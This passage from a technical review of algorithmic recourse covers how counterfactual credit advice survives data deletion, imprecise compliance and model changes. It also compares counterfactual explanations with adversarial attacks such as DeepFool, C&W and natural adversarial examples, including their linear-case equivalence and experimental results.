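Here $X$ contains all the training inputs, and $x_i$ contains the deleted person's inputs. The residual $r_i$ is the model's error on that person, and the leverage $h_{ii}$ measures how unusual the person's data are. The most damaging deletions therefore involve unusual people whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The change in anyone's predicted score is at most the length of $d_i$ times the length of their recommended profile.

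The main experiments used HELOC and a survey of 21,790 American law students. Anyone with a predicted score below the median needed advice, and the advice failed if the updated model put the recommended profile back below the median. A greedy search tried deleting each record in turn, kept the most harmful deletion, refitted the model and repeated this up to 14 times.

In the results section, deleting five records invalidated up to 95% of the advice for linear models. Invalidating a similar share took about nine deletions for a kernel model approximating a very wide neural network. The abstract gives two deletions for the 95% figure and the list of contributions gives one, so "as few as two" is the paper's headline claim, not a typical result.

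Deleting records at random did far less harm. The target was the median, which helps explain why deleting a few chosen records had such a large effect. Advice that only just reaches a threshold fails as soon as the updated model scores it slightly lower.

Keeping advice close to real data did not prevent this. CEM, one of the tested methods, uses a generative model to do so, and it showed much the same pattern as the others. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test C-CHVAE. Removing the most influential records before training lowered the invalidation rate by at most six percentage points. The researchers suggest that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, might help more, but did not test this.

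### Letting the applicant choose the risk

Advice can fail without any change to the model, because people rarely follow it exactly. Someone told to earn $500 more may get a raise of $499.95. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) lets the applicant choose an acceptable probability of failure, $r$. Its method, PROBE, then looks for advice that requires only small changes and keeps the probability of failure at or below $r$.

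PROBE treats the applicant's imprecision as random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. It approximates the probability that the advice fails as

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{f(\check{x})}{\sigma\,\|\nabla f(\check{x})\|}\right),$$

where $\check{x}$ is the recommended profile, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a linear model, the fraction is simply the distance past the threshold, counted in standard deviations of noise. Advice exactly at the threshold fails half the time. A 35% risk requires a margin of about 0.39 standard deviations, and a 5% risk requires about 1.64. The search adds a penalty whenever the estimated risk exceeds $r$, alongside the usual terms for the score and the size of the change.

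The main tests set $r$ to 35% and $\sigma$ to 0.1, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. On Give Me Some Credit with logistic regression, advice from Wachter's method failed 45% of the time at an average cost of 0.49, while PROBE's failed 24% of the time at an average cost of 0.60. With a neural network, advice from Wachter's method failed 43% of the time at an average cost of 0.26, while PROBE's failed 25% of the time at an average cost of 0.47.

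Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared PROBE with ROAR, a method by Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues that looks for advice that still works after the worst model change within a set range. Under logistic regression, ROAR's advice almost never failed, but the changes it recommended were nearly three times as large as PROBE's, at 1.74. With the neural network, ROAR found working advice for only 6% of applicants. The comparison favours PROBE somewhat, because it tests whether advice still works when people follow it imprecisely, while ROAR was built for changes of model.

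A margin past the threshold should also help against small model changes, since these too move a profile's score up or down. But PROBE's stated risk doesn't cover model changes, so an applicant who chooses a 5% risk can't rely on that figure if the bank switches to a random forest.

### Does data support protect applicants?

Most later methods build in a margin more directly. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) list 18 methods designed for changes within one kind of model and only three for predictive multiplicity. The 2020 paper is the earliest of those three. Several methods look for profiles with higher scores. Emily Black and colleagues found that a high score alone may not be enough in complex models, so they also look for regions where the score changes slowly. Other methods also require high scores for the profile's neighbours.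 These conditions all concern the classifier's behaviour around a profile, and a profile could meet them without lying near real people.

Another approach is to search for profiles that several known models approve. *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, 2023) confirms that, for neural networks, existing methods often produce advice that other models reject. It proposes a method with a guarantee, which covers only the models included in the calculation.

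Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. Their method, DensityFlow, learns to move people towards regions where data with the desired outcome are common. They tested its advice on seven different classifiers, including nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and several kinds of tree-based model. On census income data, the classifiers disagreed sharply more often where data were sparse. The pattern on HELOC was similar but less regular.

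They then removed the part of the method that measures density. The table gives the average share of the advice that the seven classifiers accepted, with CeFlow and BetaRCE for comparison. CeFlow also learns what realistic data look like, while BetaRCE is designed to find advice that still works after a model is retrained.

| Data set | DensityFlow | Without density | CeFlow | BetaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
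| Adult (incomes) | 90.1% | 81.5% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 72.9% | 64.2% | 38.5% | 59.2% |
| HELOC | 75.7% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 76.5% |
| Blood (donations) | 66.2% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 28.5% |

Removing density lowered acceptance on all four data sets, which supports the 2020 finding. The drop on HELOC was small compared with the variation between runs. BetaRCE did slightly better there at a lower cost, so density was not essential.

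CeFlow's results show that a model of realistic data doesn't by itself make advice robust. On the income data, its changes were about two and a half times as large as DensityFlow's, yet far fewer of them worked, so larger changes evidently aren't enough either. CeFlow was at a disadvantage, though, because it generated its advice from a single neural network, while DensityFlow could query all seven classifiers during training. Tan and colleagues did not test C-CHVAE, but they object that methods of its type don't steer explicitly towards dense regions. The objection seems fair, because C-CHVAE accepts the first approved profile its search finds, even one at the edge of the data.

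Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, present LAPACE, an autoencoder method meant in part to make advice more robust to model changes. It learns several typical codes for each outcome and draws a path from the applicant's code to one of the codes for approval. Profiles early on the path are close to the applicant's, and later ones are more typical of approved people, so applicants can choose how far to go.

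Recent work thus supports a weaker claim than the 2020 paper's. Advice tends to survive a change of model better where data with the desired outcome are dense, but resembling real data does not guarantee that it will survive. Tan and colleagues also warn that some groups are sparsely represented in historical data. For a creditworthy applicant from such a group, a method that requires dense data may rule out a realistic route to approval or recommend an unnecessarily large change.

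## Whether counterfactual explanations are adversarial examples

If advice gets an applicant a loan without making them better able to repay it, it exploits an error in the classifier, much as an adversarial example does. The best-known adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier misclassifies them.

Both searches look for a small change to an input that alters the classifier's output. Wachter and colleagues noticed this in 2017 and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In their 2022 AISTATS paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal, Joshi, Upadhyay and Lakkaraju set out to measure how far the resemblance goes. They compare Wachter's method and C-CHVAE with three attacks:

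- DeepFool, by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, follows the gradient of the classifier's score until the decision changes.
- The C&W attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, also uses the gradient, but balances the size of the change against a penalty for failing to change the decision.
- Natural adversarial examples (NAE), by Zhengli Zhao and colleagues, come from a search in the latent space of a generative model.

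### The linear case

Suppose the score is linear, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and let $m = s - f(x)$ be the score the applicant still lacks. With squared straight-line distance, Wachter's method looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$(w^\top \delta - m)^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|^2.$$

Movement at right angles to $w$ adds distance without raising the score, so the best change has the form $\delta = t\,w$. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $t = m/(\lambda + \|w\|^2)$. The two methods therefore move the applicant by

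$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}} = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\,w \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If the target score is 0, then $m = -f(x)$, and the two changes coincide as $\lambda$ tends to 0.

When $w = (1, 2)$, so $\|w\|^2 = 5$, and $f(x) = -5$, DeepFool raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 2, which brings the score to exactly 0. With $\lambda = 5$, Wachter's method moves half as far and leaves the applicant's score at −2.5. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it raises the features by about 0.99 and 1.98, which leaves the score at about −0.05.

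In the preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues get this limit wrong because they drop a factor of $1/\lambda$ in one step of the proof. They conclude that the methods coincide at an "optimal" value, $\lambda = \|w\|^2/(\|w\|^2 - 1)$. In the example this is 1.25, but the correct formula then gives a change of (0.8, 1.6) and a score of −1. They also note that their optimal value can be negative, which would reward moving people farther away. The published version restores the missing factor and states the equivalence as a limit.

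For the C&W attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a change of $c\,w$, where $c$ is the weight on the penalty. This matches the limit of Wachter's method when $c = m/\|w\|^2$, which is 1 in the example. With a target score of 0, the match is broader than they claim, because their formula holds only while the applicant is still short of approval. When $c$ exceeds 1, the penalty is zero at the threshold and going farther only adds distance, so the best change is still (1, 2).

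These equivalences hold because a straight boundary has exactly one nearest point in straight-line distance, and all three methods look for it. They would not agree if Wachter's method used the distance its inventors recommended, the sum of absolute changes. Under that distance, if both features have the same typical spread, the smallest change that gains 5 points is to raise only the second feature, by 2.5. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their results can accommodate Wachter's scaling of the features, but scaling does not remove this difference.

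They also derive upper bounds on how far apart the outputs can be when the settings don't match. For Wachter's method and DeepFool, the bound is

$$\left\| \frac{m}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\right) + \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, I \right\| \, \|w\|,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 5$ in the example, the bound equals the true distance of about 1.12. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the true distance shrinks to 0.02 while the bound grows to about 221. The matrix norm allows for movement at right angles to $w$, which neither method makes, and this part grows without limit as $\lambda$ falls. The bound is therefore least informative exactly where the methods agree best. In the experiments no output violated a bound, but for a linear model none could.

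### C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples

Like C-CHVAE, NAE looks for the smallest change to an input's code that changes the classifier's decision. The original NAE uses a generative adversarial network and a separately trained network that turns inputs into codes, instead of C-CHVAE's variational autoencoder. Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that both methods share the same networks and that no features are immutable. Under these assumptions, the two objectives are identical except for the name of a variable.

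The second assumption matters more for applicants because it removes C-CHVAE's protection of features such as age. Still, the result shows that searching among realistic profiles is not enough to distinguish advice from an attack.

The paper also bounds the distance between the two outputs. Suppose the decoder never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, and the two searches succeed at distances $r_C$ and $r_{\text{NAE}}$ from the person's code. Then

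$$\|x_C - x_{\text{NAE}}\| \le L\,(r_C + r_{\text{NAE}}).$$

This is the triangle inequality. Two people who each live within a mile of a station live at most two miles apart, but they may live on opposite sides of it. Likewise, the bound allows the two methods to move an applicant in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that their advice is similar.

### How closely the outputs agree

The experiments used three data sets: Adult, with 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000; COMPAS, with 10,000 criminal defendants; and German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications. The classifiers were logistic regression and a small neural network. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed every feature to change and used straight-line distance throughout.

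Their first measure is the share of people for whom a counterfactual and an adversarial example nearly coincide:

$$d_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big\|x^{(i)}_{\text{CE}} - x^{(i)}_{\text{AE}}\big\| < \theta\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $d$ is the number of features, which are each scaled between 0 and 1, and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Wachter's method matched DeepFool and the C&W attack well even at strict thresholds, and C-CHVAE matched NAE.

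However, quite different advice can count as a match at the loosest threshold. With 20 features, suppose the counterfactual raises only income, by 0.3 of its range, and the attack lowers only debt, by 0.3 of its range. The distance between them is about 0.42, and dividing it by $\sqrt{20}$ gives 0.095, just under the threshold.

The second measure is a rank correlation, which tests whether two methods rank the features in the same order by how much they change them. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for logistic regression:

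| Data set | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and C&W | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and NAE | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| COMPAS | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| German Credit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The neural network gave a similar pattern. With either classifier, each counterfactual method had a correlation between 0.90 and 1.00 with the attack that best matched it. Correlations between a method that works directly on the features and one that works in the latent space ranged from 0.44 to 0.86.

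C-CHVAE and NAE agree in large part because the experimenters gave both the same autoencoder, which made their random searches nearly identical. The agreement between Wachter's method and the two gradient attacks is better evidence when the model is a neural network than when it is a logistic regression, where the theory predicts a perfect correlation. The correlations for logistic regression were 0.88 to 0.95, presumably short of perfect because of how the programs carry out the search.

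So a method's output depends more on where it searches than on whether its inventors meant it for advice or attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers are "tricking their own models" when they issue counterfactual explanations. Similarity between outputs can't settle this, because none of these tests measures whether the recommended profiles deserve approval.

### Understandable features and true labels

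Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are formally the same problem, and ask why the first seems to produce explanations and the second baffling errors. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many features, and that altered images are not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift reject both answers. Jiawei Su and colleagues fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, so concentrating the change is not enough to make it an explanation. Other researchers printed altered images and photographed them, and the photographs still fooled the classifier, so such images can occur in the world.

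Their own answer is that the features must mean something to the person receiving the explanation. Applicants know what a higher income is, but nobody learns much from hearing that an image would have been classified as a "building" if one pixel had been redder. To explain image classifiers this way, researchers would first have to find concepts that people understand inside the network. An explanation might then mention a unit that responds to hubcaps.

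Credit advice is easy to understand, but an understandable change can still fool a classifier. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines an applicant who gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. The number of pets is as easy to understand as income, but it has no bearing on whether she will repay.

According to Freiesleben, the main difference concerns the true label, the answer the classifier should have given. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, because one could find the nearest input that it classifies differently, but it would have no adversarial examples, because it would make no mistakes. The two concepts therefore differ, even though a particular input can be an instance of both.

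Freiesleben's second, less important difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an attack only has to be close enough to serve its purpose. A counterfactual that is further away than necessary may include changes that don't affect the decision. For example, an applicant who is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man might wrongly conclude that her gender counted against her.

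Using the true label requires someone to know it. People can usually say what an altered image shows, but no one can observe whether an applicant would have repaid with an income she never had. Browne and Swift go further and argue that loan decisions have no independent ground truth, because the decision itself determines what happens. That seems too strong, since borrowers do repay or default, but a lender sees this outcome only for the people it lends to. Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown and offers no formal test that avoids them. One suggestion is to treat a change as adversarial if it alters the decision through causally irrelevant features. This test would classify the invented pets as adversarial, but it requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have.

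### Advice that has to convince a human panel

In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Tobias Leemann, Pawelczyk, Bardh Prenkaj and Kasneci build on Freiesleben's distinction. They imagine a bank where a classifier scores applications but a panel of human experts makes the final decision, partly because European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The panel's decision, $y(x)$, serves as the true label. A profile $x'$ is non-adversarial recourse for an applicant $x$ if

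$$d(x, x') < \epsilon, \quad f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y(x').$$

The profile is close to the applicant's, it changes the classifier's decision, and the panel agrees with the new decision. An adversarial example meets the first two conditions but not the third. Unlike Freiesleben, Leemann and colleagues do not require recourse to be as close as possible to the applicant's profile, so by their definitions every adversarial example is also recourse.

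They describe the aim as changing the true label too, but the formal definition does not always require that. If the classifier wrongly refused someone whom the panel would have approved, a trivial change that corrects the mistake also qualifies. This seems reasonable, since such an applicant has nothing to improve.

A larger limitation is that Leemann and colleagues use the panel's approval as a proxy for creditworthiness. Experts can also be wrong about who will repay, and an applicant may learn to impress them without becoming more likely to repay. Gunnar König and colleagues had proposed recourse meant to improve the real outcome, but it requires causal information. Leemann and colleagues don't need that information because they aim only for the panel's approval.

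They first examine whether a better measure of distance would help. They assume that only some features affect the true label and the rest are noise. For a linear model, they derive weights that maximise the expected share of the change that falls on relevant features. Under one version of this measure, the advice changes each feature in proportion to the estimated probability that it matters, so a feature with a probability of 0.9 moves nine times as far as one with a probability of 0.1. These estimates come from the model's coefficients, since a large coefficient is less likely to be noise.

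### Six methods on simulated decisions

The experiments compared three recourse methods with three attacks. The recourse methods were Wachter's, AR and DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals for each person. The attacks were DeepFool, C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and moves the result back whenever it gets too far from the original input. The datasets were law school admissions, German Credit, HELOC and COMPAS.

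Leemann and colleagues simulated the panel rather than recruiting human experts. They set aside some of the training data and used a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each profile the majority label of the five most similar people. The rule used only the features that the researchers considered relevant, which for German Credit were 5 of the 19. They then trained the classifier on the rule's labels but gave it all the features, so the other features were noise by construction. On COMPAS, one of the three features that determined the "true" labels was age, which people cannot change at will.

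If the simulated panel rejected a recommended profile, the applicant went farther in the same direction, increasing the change by 10% with each of up to five retries. The change at a fifth retry was about 61% larger than the one originally recommended. This mimics someone who keeps saving after a second refusal, though real applicants may not be able to change all their features in proportion.

DiCE and PGD usually did best at finding profiles that both the classifier and the panel approved. C&W and DeepFool also often did better than Wachter's method. So on tabular data, a method designed for attacks can produce sounder recommendations than one designed for recourse.

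However, the attacks usually required larger changes, which probably explains part of their success. PGD could search within a distance of 2 from the applicant, on features measured in standard deviations, so its changes could be far from imperceptible. Wachter's method ran with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, without the usual search for a suitable value. The ranking therefore compares particular versions of the methods, and a recourse method allowed to make equally large changes might have done equally well.

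Changing the distance measure helped only slightly. The weights derived from the theory usually scored best, but on the admissions data the differences were not statistically significant.

Changing the classifier made more difference. Leemann and colleagues trained logistic regression models with and without randomly flipping 25% of the training labels. Flipping the labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5% to 5%, but on every data set the advice from the model trained with flipped labels tended to be more adversarial. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs altered by an attack. This helped substantially on the admissions data and less on the other three data sets.

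They conclude that an accurate and robust model matters more than the cost function. The direction of the effect is almost guaranteed, because a classifier that always agreed with the panel could not produce adversarial recourse. The relative sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because corrupting a quarter of the labels is a drastic intervention and there is no common scale for comparing it with reweighting the features. The simulated panel may also favour adversarial training, since a nearest-neighbour rule tends to classify similar people alike.

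Leemann and colleagues did not test C-CHVAE or any other method designed to keep advice near real data. They suggest that staying near real data should help, because a reasonable classifier is right more often than chance about people like those in its training data. That gives an applicant only modest assurance, though, and the match between C-CHVAE and NAE shows that a classifier can still misclassify a realistic profile.

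### Changing the classifier instead of the search

Research on images also suggests that the classifier matters. Jeanneret (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, notes that attacks on robust classifiers produce meaningful changes, so these attacks are useful for counterfactual explanations. But an explanation method has to work on whatever classifier someone wants to explain, and applying attacks directly to a non-robust one is impractical. An outside auditor, for example, has to explain the classifier a lender already uses, even though the lender could retrain it before giving advice.

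*Counterfactual Training* (2026) approaches the problem from the lender's side, changing how a model learns so that its counterfactuals become more plausible and respect limits on what people can change. Its experiments also examine robustness to attacks. The paper thus treats good advice and resistance to attack as related properties of the model, as the 2024 results suggest they are.

The requirement that advice also be right about the true label has not become standard. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still defines a counterfactual as the closest point that changes the model's prediction, and calls this definition popular in research on fairness and on the long-term effects of recourse. By that definition, advice to report two more pets would count as a success.
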